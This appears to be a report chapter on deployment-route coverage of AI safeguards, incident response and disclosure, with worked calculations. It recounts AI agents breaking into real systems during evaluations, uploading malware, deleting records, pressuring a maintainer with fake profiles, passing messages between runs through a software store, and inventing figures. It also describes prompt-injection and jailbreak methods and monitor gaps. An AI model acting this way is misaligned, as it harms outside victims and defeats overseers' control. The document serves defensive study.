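The consumer app is the easiest route to fix because one company controls the model, the servers and the accounts. Control is more divided on the other commercial routes. If a cloud reseller runs the model on its own servers, the developer may have to supply a classifier as software and wait for the reseller to install it. The developer also may not know who the reseller's customers are. Someone it banned from its app could regain access to the model as an employee of one of those customers.

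Older models are a problem because attackers don't always need the newest one. If last year's model can already explain a dangerous step, a safeguard on this year's model won't stop them from learning it. A developer can retire the old model, but customers who have built software on it will want months of notice. A developer can't retire a model whose weights are public. It can publish a safer version and ask people to switch, but attackers have no reason to.

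The internal route, which customers never see, often has the most capable models and the fewest safeguards. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that models inside the companies may have had little safety testing and may run without internal safeguards. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, reports that Chan called this "potentially a factor" in that year's incidents but didn't link it to a specific case. The Hugging Face break-in is at least one clear example, since OpenAI has acknowledged that it intentionally left its safeguards off in the test that led to it. Chan also suspects that published evaluations don't represent the settings where companies use their models.

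### Calculating coverage

A fix stops an attempt only if it is active on the route and works against that attempt. If a fix stops 95% of the attempts it meets, and the routes that have it receive 90% of all attempts, it stops:

0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, or 85.5%

Out of 1,000 attempts, 900 use routes with the fix, which blocks 855 and misses 45. The other 100 use routes without the fix, and all succeed. The routes without the fix therefore account for more than two-thirds of the 145 successful attempts, although they receive only a tenth of all attempts.

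| Change | Calculation | Attempts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 × 0.95 | 85.5% |
| Engineers improve the fix from 95% to 99% | 0.90 × 0.99 | 89.1% |
| They extend coverage from 90% to 99% | 0.99 × 0.95 | 94.1% |
| Half of the blocked attempts move to an uncovered route | 0.855 × 0.5 | 42.8% |
| All attackers move to an uncovered route | 0 × 0.95 | 0% |

Even a perfect fix could stop only 90% of attempts, because the original coverage left out the routes used for the other 10%. Covering those routes matters more here than improving the classifier, though a team that has spent months on the classifier may find it more natural to keep working on it.

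The last two rows matter most for deliberate misuse. Unlike an ordinary user who encounters harmful content by accident, an attacker will look for another route to it and needs to find only one. For attackers who have found a route the fix doesn't cover, the effective coverage is zero, however high the average is.

Fixes can also work better on some routes than on others. The general formula multiplies each route's share of attempts by the fix's success rate there and adds up the results. Suppose that the consumer app receives 60% of attempts and the fix stops 95% of them, the API receives 30% and the fix stops 80%, and an older model receives 10% and has no fix:

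(0.60 × 0.95) + (0.30 × 0.80) + (0.10 × 0) = 0.81, or 81%

Coverage should be calculated as a share of harmful attempts, although these are much harder to measure than traffic. If a contractor platform without the classifier receives 1% of a company's traffic, the company can truthfully report that the classifier covers 99% of requests. But if half of all serious attempts come from attackers who have found work as contractors, a classifier that stops 95% of the attempts it covers will stop only 47.5% of the total.

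A developer needs records from the routes a fix doesn't cover to measure how attackers move between routes. Without those records, it may see attacks on its consumer app fall after the fix and conclude that attackers have given up, when they have switched to another route.

### Contractors without the biological classifiers

Anthropic's contractor platforms had both a gap in safeguards and missing records. The company pays people to talk to its models and rate the answers, and uses the results in training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed that for eleven months its classifiers against biological weapons had not run on these conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the fullest press account and quotes the report at length.

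Anthropic first released models with these classifiers in May 2025. Until April 2026, however, about 50,000 people could use its models without the classifiers through the feedback platforms, and these people generated around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations rather than only score a fixed set of answers. Outside firms had vetted these workers, but many of the firms couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic plans for. The report concedes that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these firms, for instance as a red teamer.

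The cause was a software flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. Such a flag is a setting that makes a program treat some requests differently. This one stopped the classifiers from blocking anything on the platforms and stopped the system from recording what they flagged. Staff who checked the usual safety records would have found no alarms and could easily have taken that as a sign of good behaviour.

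Anthropic found the gap after publishing its first risk report in February 2026, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026). Because it had no record of flags, staff had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything that people had written during the period and mark harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 of the remaining 440 came from red teaming. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a few conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

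This is fairly good evidence against widespread misuse by contractors. It is weaker evidence against one careful infiltrator, because somebody hired as a red teamer would have had a good excuse for asking about pathogens. Even if all 30 sampled transcripts were harmless, about 34 of the 378 could still be harmful at the 95% upper bound. The result also depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

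The Next Web reports that Anthropic's February assessment left out the feedback platforms entirely. Anthropic had rated the risk "very low" and now says the rating should have been "low". It also believes the discovery makes it more likely that other unknown gaps of this kind exist.

A second failure on the same platforms shows how people can exploit such a gap. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outsider that a few contractors had used a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets software call the models. They had used models outside their assigned work. Their access lasted several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and reported that nobody had taken customer data or the model.

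All of these figures come from Anthropic. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the report but hadn't done so. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) credits the company for disclosing mistakes it didn't have to reveal. Anthropic says it disclosed them partly to get other developers to check for the same gap. The Next Web found no comparable disclosure from a rival, which could mean rivals have better coverage or that they haven't looked.

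### Outside evaluations without monitoring

By summer 2026, Anthropic had extended its monitoring to many of its internal agents. It reviewed the transcripts of its coding agents, confined the most autonomous ones or checked their actions with classifiers, and automatically reviewed changes to infrastructure code. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. The company watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

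On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during three cybersecurity evaluations. It later found a fourth case. According to Anthropic's (2026) assessment, the same partner had built all four tests. Each was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a target computer and retrieve hidden text. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. As is usual in tests of hacking ability, the models ran without their cyber safeguards.

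Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model also broke into outside systems, but stopped when it identified them as real. In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

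Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. No alarm during these evaluations had alerted it to the break-ins. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which the models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. Staff found a fourth in August, while preparing material for METR, in a set of transcripts the search had missed. It had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

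Afterwards, Anthropic tested whether the safeguards it already had on other routes, but not on this one, would have stopped the attacks. The cyber classifiers in Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents, and the classifiers that check autonomous actions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, would have blocked two.

Anthropic couldn't use a classifier that blocks hacking during evaluations, because evaluators need to measure how well a model hacks. Its new classifier detects attempts to escape the test environment and unexpected internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The model can still attack its assigned target. In Anthropic's tests, this live monitoring reliably detected the behaviour seen in the incidents. A separate set of monitors, which analysed the model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident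 because they relied on the model's repeated claim that its surroundings were simulated.

Pre-release auditing had not revealed the problem. Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that gave conflicting signs about whether the environment was real and could not be solved within the permitted area. It has now added such a test. In a simulation of this kind, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the later Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Better training applies wherever evaluators use the model, but at a 30% rate, other safeguards still have to catch many harmful actions. Anthropic is also unsure how well these simulations predict behaviour on the real internet.

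The company has resumed outside cyber evaluations and has asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow these rules:

- Run tests in a sealed environment without internet access by default, and check the seal before every evaluation.
- First have the model look for ways out, under close human supervision.
- Make sure that the task has a solution, since a model with an impossible task may look for one elsewhere.
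- State the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts about the environment.
- Monitor each run continuously and end it if the model exceeds its limits.

The rules don't yet cover every outside group with a less restricted model. Anthropic was still preparing similar rules for partners that use Mythos 5, which also lacks cyber safeguards. Some tests also require internet access. In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, testers had deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet. According to Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, an agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing the project. Checking that a test environment is cut off from the internet can't help when the test requires a connection, so protection depends on detecting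 and stopping actions outside the permitted scope.

Casar's letter of 10 August, which described that incident, also demanded information about Anthropic's own three incidents. He found the company's reply insufficient, and in a second letter on 2 September he complained that Anthropic hadn't released the logs or stated how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised environment. He also asked whether anyone had collected network records from the evaluations, and who was responsible for reading them. Responsibility affects coverage because even a good monitor is useless if each organisation expects the other to do the monitoring. Casar wrote that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

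thezvi also objected that outsiders couldn't check the claim that production safeguards would have prevented the attacks. Anthropic has since published the Mythos 5 transcript and more of its experiments, so outsiders can now examine what the model did, but they can't repeat the company's test of its classifiers without access to them. He was also unconvinced by Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would reveal seriously misbehaving models, since it had failed to notice these attacks.

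Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR's other work on the company that autumn doesn't resolve the questions about the incident. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only the August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though METR made no redactions. METR's November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research is also separate from the incident investigation, as The Indian Express points out in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

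### Grok's image editing

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, X users asked Grok to edit photographs of real women and, in some cases, children to show them in bikinis or underwear. Users could reach the image tools by tagging the Grok account in a public post, using buttons within X, or going to the standalone Grok app or Grok's website.

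On 9 January, Grok began replying to users on X that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. *The Verge* found that the limit applied only to requests made to the Grok account. Free users could still edit images with a button on X, in the separate Grok app, and on the Grok website.

X announced a stronger restriction on 14 January. The Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X also said it would block users from creating such images on X in places where they were illegal. The next day, *WIRED* reported that Grok's website could still produce sexualised images of real people. *The Guardian* used the standalone Grok app to turn photographs of clothed women into short videos of them undressing, and posted the result on X. Restricting the Grok account on X had therefore failed to keep such material off the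 platform.

Reuters published a larger retest on 3 February. Nine reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked the Grok chatbot for sexualised versions, often telling it that the person pictured hadn't consented. The chatbot complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January, a difference that could be due to chance. Reuters also found that the public Grok account was no longer producing sexualised images in the large numbers it had before, so the restriction had worked on the most visible route.

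The reporters' tests show that moving from X to the app or the website was easy. The tests weren't a random sample of user requests, and they can't be used to estimate how many people moved. A developer could have run the same check before its announcement by sending one forbidden request through each route.

### Making coverage the default

The most direct way to widen coverage is to send every model request through a shared safeguard service that runs the classifiers and records the results. A new product then has the safeguards from its first day unless somebody removes them. Anthropic has applied a similar principle to its networks, where its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. It is also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than the company's standard ones.

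A shared service can respond differently in different products. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI uses a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour, much like the one it uses internally. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's programming product, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the task continues. On routes such as the API, OpenAI stops the task instead, probably because ChatGPT and Codex have a screen where it can ask the user, while an API task may be running inside another company's software with nobody watching.

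The API response is safer when the flag is correct, but it makes false positives more annoying because a customer might lose hours of an agent's work to just one. OpenAI warns that it may interrupt some tasks by mistake, including long ones. If this happens often, customers may ask for an exemption or move to an older model, and either would reduce coverage.

One wrong setting in a shared service can remove protection from an entire route, as Anthropic's flag did. Developers can limit the damage by using separate settings for blocking and recording, so that a flag that lets a red teamer see a harmful answer doesn't also turn off the record of it. They can also test each route daily with a harmless phrase that the classifier has been trained to detect. If the phrase isn't both blocked and recorded, an engineer gets an alert. Such a test could have exposed the contractor gap within a day.

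A developer can apply a fix only to the routes it knows about, so it needs an inventory. Product teams can supply a first list, but they may forget the feedback platform or an old demonstration. A better check is to use server records to list every account and API key that has called the model in the past month. Any that don't match a known route need an explanation. For each route, the inventory should name the model version, the active safeguards, the date of the last test and the person responsible. Resellers would have to supply their part under contract, and the inventory will always lack copies of open-weight models.

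New products should go through a launch check even if their model has already passed one. Weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI added an appendix on its always-on "dots" agents to the model's system card, treating the new product as needing its own safety documentation. An agent that works overnight may have nobody available to review a paused action, so the response used in ChatGPT wouldn't suit it.

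Anthropic's Claude Security scans customers' code for weaknesses. Help Net Security reports that Claude Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 through it without belonging to the programme that verifies cybersecurity users. This may be sensible, because scanning code is a narrower task than open-ended chat, but a launch check should test whether a customer can make the scanner do other things, such as write an attack on somebody else's software.

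Some routes, such as those for capability tests and red teaming, will still need exemptions. The developer should record each one and give it an end date. An exemption for the contractor platform might have looked like this invented example:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Route | Feedback platform, red-teaming projects only |
| What is off | Blocking by the biological classifier |
| What stays on | Recording of flags, with a weekly review |
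| Reason | Red teamers need to see complete answers |
| Who may use it | 40 contractors whom the developer has vetted itself |
| Owner | The manager of the feedback platform |
| End date | 90 days after approval |

With a 90-day limit, an exemption granted in May 2025 would have expired in August 2025, eight months before Anthropic closed the gap. Blocking should resume automatically when an exemption expires, because a busy manager can ignore a reminder. If this interrupts legitimate testing, the testers will complain, and somebody will have to decide whether they still need the exemption.

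## Handing over from the launch team to permanent operations

Setting an exemption to expire after 90 days helps only if someone is still looking after that route when it expires. By then the launch team has usually moved on, and operations staff have to work with whatever it left behind.

### What the launch team hands over

The table lists six things operations staff need, with an invented example of each for the shop's chatbot. The chatbot's replies now pass through a filter that looks for customers' addresses.

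| Item | What it should contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open findings | Each unrepaired problem, its conditions, severity and deadline | The filter misses house numbers written as words. Medium severity, repair due on 1 March. |
| Accepted risks | Who accepted the risk, why, and what would change the decision | The chatbot confirms that an order exists. The manager accepted this because only logged-in customers can ask. |
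| Regression tests | The attacks to repeat, when to run them and what should happen | 400 requests for addresses, after every change to the model, its instructions or the filter. No address may appear. |
| Alert thresholds | The level that sets off an alarm, and the reason for it | Five blocked replies in an hour from one account. Ordinary accounts rarely have one. |
| Named owners | A person and a deputy for every alarm and open problem | The engineer on call, then the head of customer systems |
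| Authority to withdraw a feature | Who may switch it off without asking first | The engineer on call may disconnect the order records at any hour and tells the manager afterwards. |

Accepted risks are probably the easiest to lose track of, because nobody is working on them. OpenAI's governance framework sensibly requires the company, when it accepts a model's remaining risk, to record why and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. Operations staff can watch for those conditions. For example, if the shop decides to open its chatbot to visitors without a login, the manager's reason for accepting the risk no longer applies and someone should reopen the decision.

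OpenAI also checks every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if a model's abilities haven't materially changed. But an unchanged model can still become more dangerous when attackers find a new method, so the framework also calls for a new risk assessment and an updated report when something seriously undermines the case for accepting the risk.

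An alert threshold needs a written explanation of why it was set at that level. If an alarm goes off too often, someone who answers it will eventually want to raise the threshold, and without the explanation they can't tell whether that is safe.

Software companies have handled similar transfers for years. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer and colleagues, 2016), a book by Google engineers on keeping the company's services running, describes the production readiness review. Before a reliability team agrees to run a service, it examines how the service works, what it depends on, how staff monitor it and what they do in an emergency. The team and the developers then make the necessary improvements, and the team trains its members and gradually takes over responsibility. If the service isn't ready, its developers remain responsible for it.

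This gives the developers a good reason to finish the work, since otherwise they have to keep answering the alarms themselves. An AI launch team that can leave on a fixed date, whatever the state of its safeguards, lacks that incentive. Google also found that a review just before the handover comes too late to change a service's basic design, so it began involving reliability engineers earlier. Involving the operations team earlier would help with safeguards too, because a team that first sees a classifier at the handover can hardly ask for separate settings for blocking and recording.

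The comparison with online services has limits, because customers complain within minutes when a service crashes, but someone who has jailbroken a chatbot has no reason to. A safeguard can therefore pass its review and stop working a month later without the developer noticing. The exit criteria should include a drill with a test jailbreak as well as a checklist, and the launch team should stay until operations staff have passed the drill.

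### The operating cycle

After the handover, staff detect each new problem, investigate it, contain the harm, repair the cause, retest and report. OpenAI's version of this process is its AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which the governance framework summarises.

OpenAI may learn of a problem from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff first decide whether it counts as a safety incident and how severe it is. Response teams then investigate its cause, extent and effects, and contain it if necessary. After the investigation, the company makes longer-term repairs and sometimes reviews what it should learn from the incident.

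Containment shouldn't have to wait for a full explanation. If strangers are getting addresses out of the shop's chatbot, the engineer on call can disconnect the order records before anyone knows how they worded their requests. Investigators may prefer to let an attack continue so they can study it, which is one reason to decide beforehand who has the authority to stop it.

The repair and retest resemble the rounds of attack and repair before launch, except that customers are now using the product. Staff should add the successful attack and variations on it to the regression tests. They also need to check that any temporary measure has ended. An emergency filter that blocks every reply containing a number might be reasonable for one night, but leaving it on would make the chatbot useless for tracking parcels.

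OpenAI has a rapid-response programme that investigates and addresses new findings around the clock. It also has the 30-minute rule for suspected security breaches in its own research. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the pause is automatic if staff can't resolve the alert within that time. An automatic pause is useful because nobody has to decide, alone and at night, to interrupt an expensive training run.

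Anthropic's comparable monitor for evaluations ends the task before it alerts a person. This gives an agent less time to do damage, but a false alarm interrupts legitimate work. Under OpenAI's rule, staff can clear a false alarm without interrupting the work, but a real attack might continue for 30 minutes. Neither approach stops an attack that the monitor misses, and OpenAI's 30-minute period starts only when there is an alert.

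### How delay adds to the harm

The number of successful attacks depends on how many succeed each day and how long the company takes to stop them:

successes = successes per day × (days to detect + days to build the fix + days to roll it out)

Suppose that a jailbreak succeeds 50 times a day. The company takes four days to notice it, one to build a fix and five to install the fix everywhere:

50 × (4 + 1 + 5) = 500

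If the company noticed the jailbreak in two days instead of four, it would prevent 100 of these. The next table compares this with other improvements.

| Change | Calculation | Successes | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 × (4 + 1 + 5) | 500 | 0 |
| Halve the time to build the fix | 50 × (4 + 0.5 + 5) | 475 | 25 |
| Halve the time to detect | 50 × (2 + 1 + 5) | 400 | 100 |
| Halve the time to roll out | 50 × (4 + 1 + 2.5) | 375 | 125 |
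| Block 80% of attacks with a stopgap as soon as staff detect the problem | (50 × 4) + (10 × 6) | 260 | 240 |

Faster engineering helps least here because building the fix takes only one of the ten days. The stopgap helps most, although it is a worse safeguard than the final fix.

The calculation assumes that the fix protects nobody until the roll-out is complete. If protection rose steadily over the five days, it would prevent about 125 successes during the roll-out. A constant 50 a day is also a simplification, because a jailbreak posted online may spread. If successes started at 50 a day and grew by 20% daily, there would be about 1,300 over ten days. Saving two days would then prevent about 470 of them, more than a third of the total instead of a fifth.

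A company rarely knows the daily figure while an attack is happening. If it kept the conversations, it can estimate the figure afterwards by running the new classifier over them. Anthropic did something similar when it searched old transcripts from its contractor platforms. The total doesn't measure severity, so staff should calculate separately for a rude reply and a leaked address.

### Repairing agents against hidden instructions

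If a developer's own testers find an attack before criminals do, there may be no successful criminal attacks to count, so developers keep attacking their own products after launch. Much of this testing concerns prompt injection, in which someone hides hostile instructions in a web page, email or document that an agent will read. The attacker doesn't need an account with the AI company, so banning accounts doesn't help.

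In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI describes its routine for testing Atlas, a web browser with a built-in ChatGPT agent. OpenAI trained a language model to act as the attacker. This model writes a hidden instruction, tries it on the agent in a simulation, then uses the agent's reasoning and actions to revise the instruction and try again. In one example, the attacker placed a malicious e-mail in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the e-mail and instead sent the user's boss a letter of resignation.

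When the attacker finds a new class of successful attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it and uses records of the attack to improve the safeguards around the model. In December 2025, it gave Atlas users a newly trained agent after one such discovery. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online fraud and doesn't expect to ever solve it completely, so the work needs a permanent team.

Google DeepMind runs a similar programme for its Gemini models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi et al., 2025) describes automated attacks that run continuously against past, current and future versions. The attacks try, for instance, to make an assistant with e-mail access send the user's private information to a stranger. The attacking software adjusts its wording after each failure.

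Shi and colleagues found that several defences looked strong against a fixed list of attacks but did much worse when the attacker could adapt to them. They also found that a more capable model isn't necessarily a safer one. Operations staff therefore need to run adaptive attacks as well as regression tests.

Both accounts come from the companies that make the products. They are good evidence that continuous testing finds new weaknesses, but they can't show how many attacks on real users either company has prevented.

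### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a dispute over one jailbreak took Claude Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June, together with the less restricted Mythos 5. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's statement, quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, the government gave no details of its security concern in its letter.

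Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order was issued because researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify security flaws in software despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic argued that the finding wasn't serious because, in its tests, many less capable models could find the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who runs Luta Security, came to a similar view. In a report by *The Atlantic* quoted by Willison (2026), she said that Fable refused to review deliberately insecure code for security issues but complied when the testers asked it to "fix this code",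 with some further manual steps. She saw this as the model working as intended for defenders.

The comparison with Haiku is strong evidence that the particular results in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. It doesn't show what the same wording might do with harder code, because weak and strong models can both find easy flaws. The greater danger would be if a request to "fix" a well-protected program led Fable to reveal a flaw other models miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Mythos's special abilities. Moussouris wasn't paid for her opinion, but Anthropic had given her the report. Without knowing the government's reasons, outsiders have little to weigh against the company's case.

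Part of the disagreement comes from how Anthropic designs its classifiers. It sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones, and for Fable 5 it made this margin larger than ever before. A jailbreak may get the model to answer a request in this margin without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic classes the jailbreaks reported by that time as minor ones of this kind, distinct from narrow jailbreaks, which release one harmful ability, and from universal ones. Someone who sees only that the model answered a request it was supposed to refuse can't tell which kind of jailbreak it was.

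Anthropic still repaired the weakness by training a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming, probably because the phrase it has to block is so close to an ordinary request for help. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extremely strong.

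The government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products the next day, while customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services had to wait longer. The order restricted who could use the model, but Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing it from everyone. Other developers could prepare for similar orders by working out in advance which groups of users they can separate, and how quickly.

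### Rating jailbreaks

After the suspension, Anthropic proposed a common way to rate jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The table applies the proposal's four criteria to the Fable case. The judgements in the last column are illustrative and rely on Anthropic's and Moussouris's accounts.

| Criterion | What gives a high score | The Fable jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
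| Capability gain | The jailbreak provides much more than existing tools, even to experts | Low, if weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Low in Anthropic's view, though harder code could change this |
| Ease of weaponization | It works at once, without skilled prompting | Medium, because the wording is simple but manual steps followed |
| Discoverability | Anyone can find the technique online | Low at first, higher once the press had described it |

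The third and fourth scores would have been worrying if the first had been high, because a simple, well-known trick is an emergency when it brings a large capability gain but not when it adds nothing to existing tools. Anthropic's outline doesn't explain how to combine the four scores, so a government that added them might reach a different conclusion from a company that multiplied them.

For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to begin temporary measures as soon as it confirms their severity. It is creating a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports 24 hours a day, and it opened a programme for researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. OpenAI's plan for a common rating, announced in September, has the same purpose. A shared scale would help operations staff most when they have to decide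 whom to contact about a report that arrives at night.

### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In the Fable case, everyone knew about the problem and argued about its severity. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's national health insurance system, and OpenAI apparently didn't know for nearly two months.

OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test, and ran it without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from e-mails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, another government body. It then found a way to make the Medicare server carry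 out its instructions without an account or a password.

OpenAI said in its notification that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or passwords. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent viewed unpublished summary statistics and the names of internal files.

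| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's security staff find the e-mail | 84 |
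| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national security officials hear of it | 92 |

Some reports date the breach to 18 June, probably because it was still the 18th in the United States.

OpenAI found the incident during the review that followed the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the review covered 50 petabytes of data, with AI flagging material for people to examine. Finding one break-in among billions of test and training runs is difficult, so the delay until August is partly understandable. But the review was necessary only because nobody caught the agent at the time. The agent seems to have finished in about an hour, so only live monitoring could have stopped it.

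The 29 days between the internal record and the e-mail are much harder to defend. OpenAI attributed them to "validating and investigating the facts". During that time it knew of a weakness in a government server that the government apparently didn't know about, and anybody else who found it could have used it too. OpenAI then sent its warning to a public mailbox for security tips, which the agency checked only once a day, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone there read it. A company with a round-the-clock response team should at least have telephoned. The Australian side was slow too, as the news took about another week to get from the agency's security staff to the prime minister's office.

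Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September and complained about the delay and manner of the notification. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him admitting that the company's response "was not good enough". He said OpenAI had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

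Kwon described the breaches as accidental and not very sophisticated, which suggests that a monitor should have been able to recognise the agent's behaviour easily. OpenAI promised to notify affected organisations immediately, give them regular updates, monitor the training of new models more closely and extend its review back to November 2025. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations.

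Nine days after the hearing, Lehane described the new practice slightly differently, saying that OpenAI contacts an organisation immediately once it is "confident" that it has identified an incident. He didn't commit to a number of days and said that governments should set their own deadlines. He was right that some governments expect a thorough analysis while others want to hear at once. But if OpenAI waits until it is confident, it could repeat the August delay, because it was also checking facts then. It would be safer to send a short warning, marked as unconfirmed, as soon as staff have a plausible case, and to send the analysis later.

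The order of steps in OpenAI's incident plan may make such delays more likely. Staff gather information from the investigation and the repair before they report to the authorities. That suits a regulator who wants a complete account, but the owner of a vulnerable server needs the warning much earlier, while containment is still possible.

### OpenAI's disclosure deadlines

On 16 September, six days after its e-mail to Services Australia, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents in which its models behave in unintended ways. Reuters had recently revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI had known about the takeover but hadn't disclosed it, on the grounds that it wasn't a security incident.

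Under the framework, any employee can report a suspected case to the safety and alignment teams. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe three tracks:

- OpenAI publishes a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days.
- It publishes a case that needs a minor investigation within 12 business days.
- Larger investigations take longer, with no fixed number of days. This track generally applies to complex cases that involve other organisations.

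Employees who think OpenAI should disclose a case can appeal to senior leaders if others overrule them. The company may publish a first notice before it finishes an investigation, but legal, security and similar obligations can delay the details.

If the Medicare breach had been on the 12-day track from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to publish it by 28 August, almost two weeks before it e-mailed the agency. But the breach involved another organisation, so it would probably have gone on the track without a deadline. The framework is therefore stricter about incidents inside OpenAI's own systems than about those an outsider most needs to know about. Its deadlines are also for telling the public, not for warning a victim.

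OpenAI published six cases with the framework. In one, models used an internal software store as a message board between training runs that were supposed to be separate. In another, a model searched the code-sharing site GitHub for leaked API keys and later made up earnings figures it couldn't find. The Medicare breach wasn't among the six, although OpenAI had known about it for at least a month. The company described the cases as a first set rather than a complete list, and warned that they don't show how often such behaviour occurs.

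### What the law requires after launch

OpenAI's disclosure deadlines are voluntary. The European Union and California have legal duties, which apply to developers of the most capable models.

The EU's AI Act requires these developers to keep assessing and reducing serious risks, and to report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines and asks developers to monitor their models after release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, notes that the reports go to the authorities rather than the public. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026.

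| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
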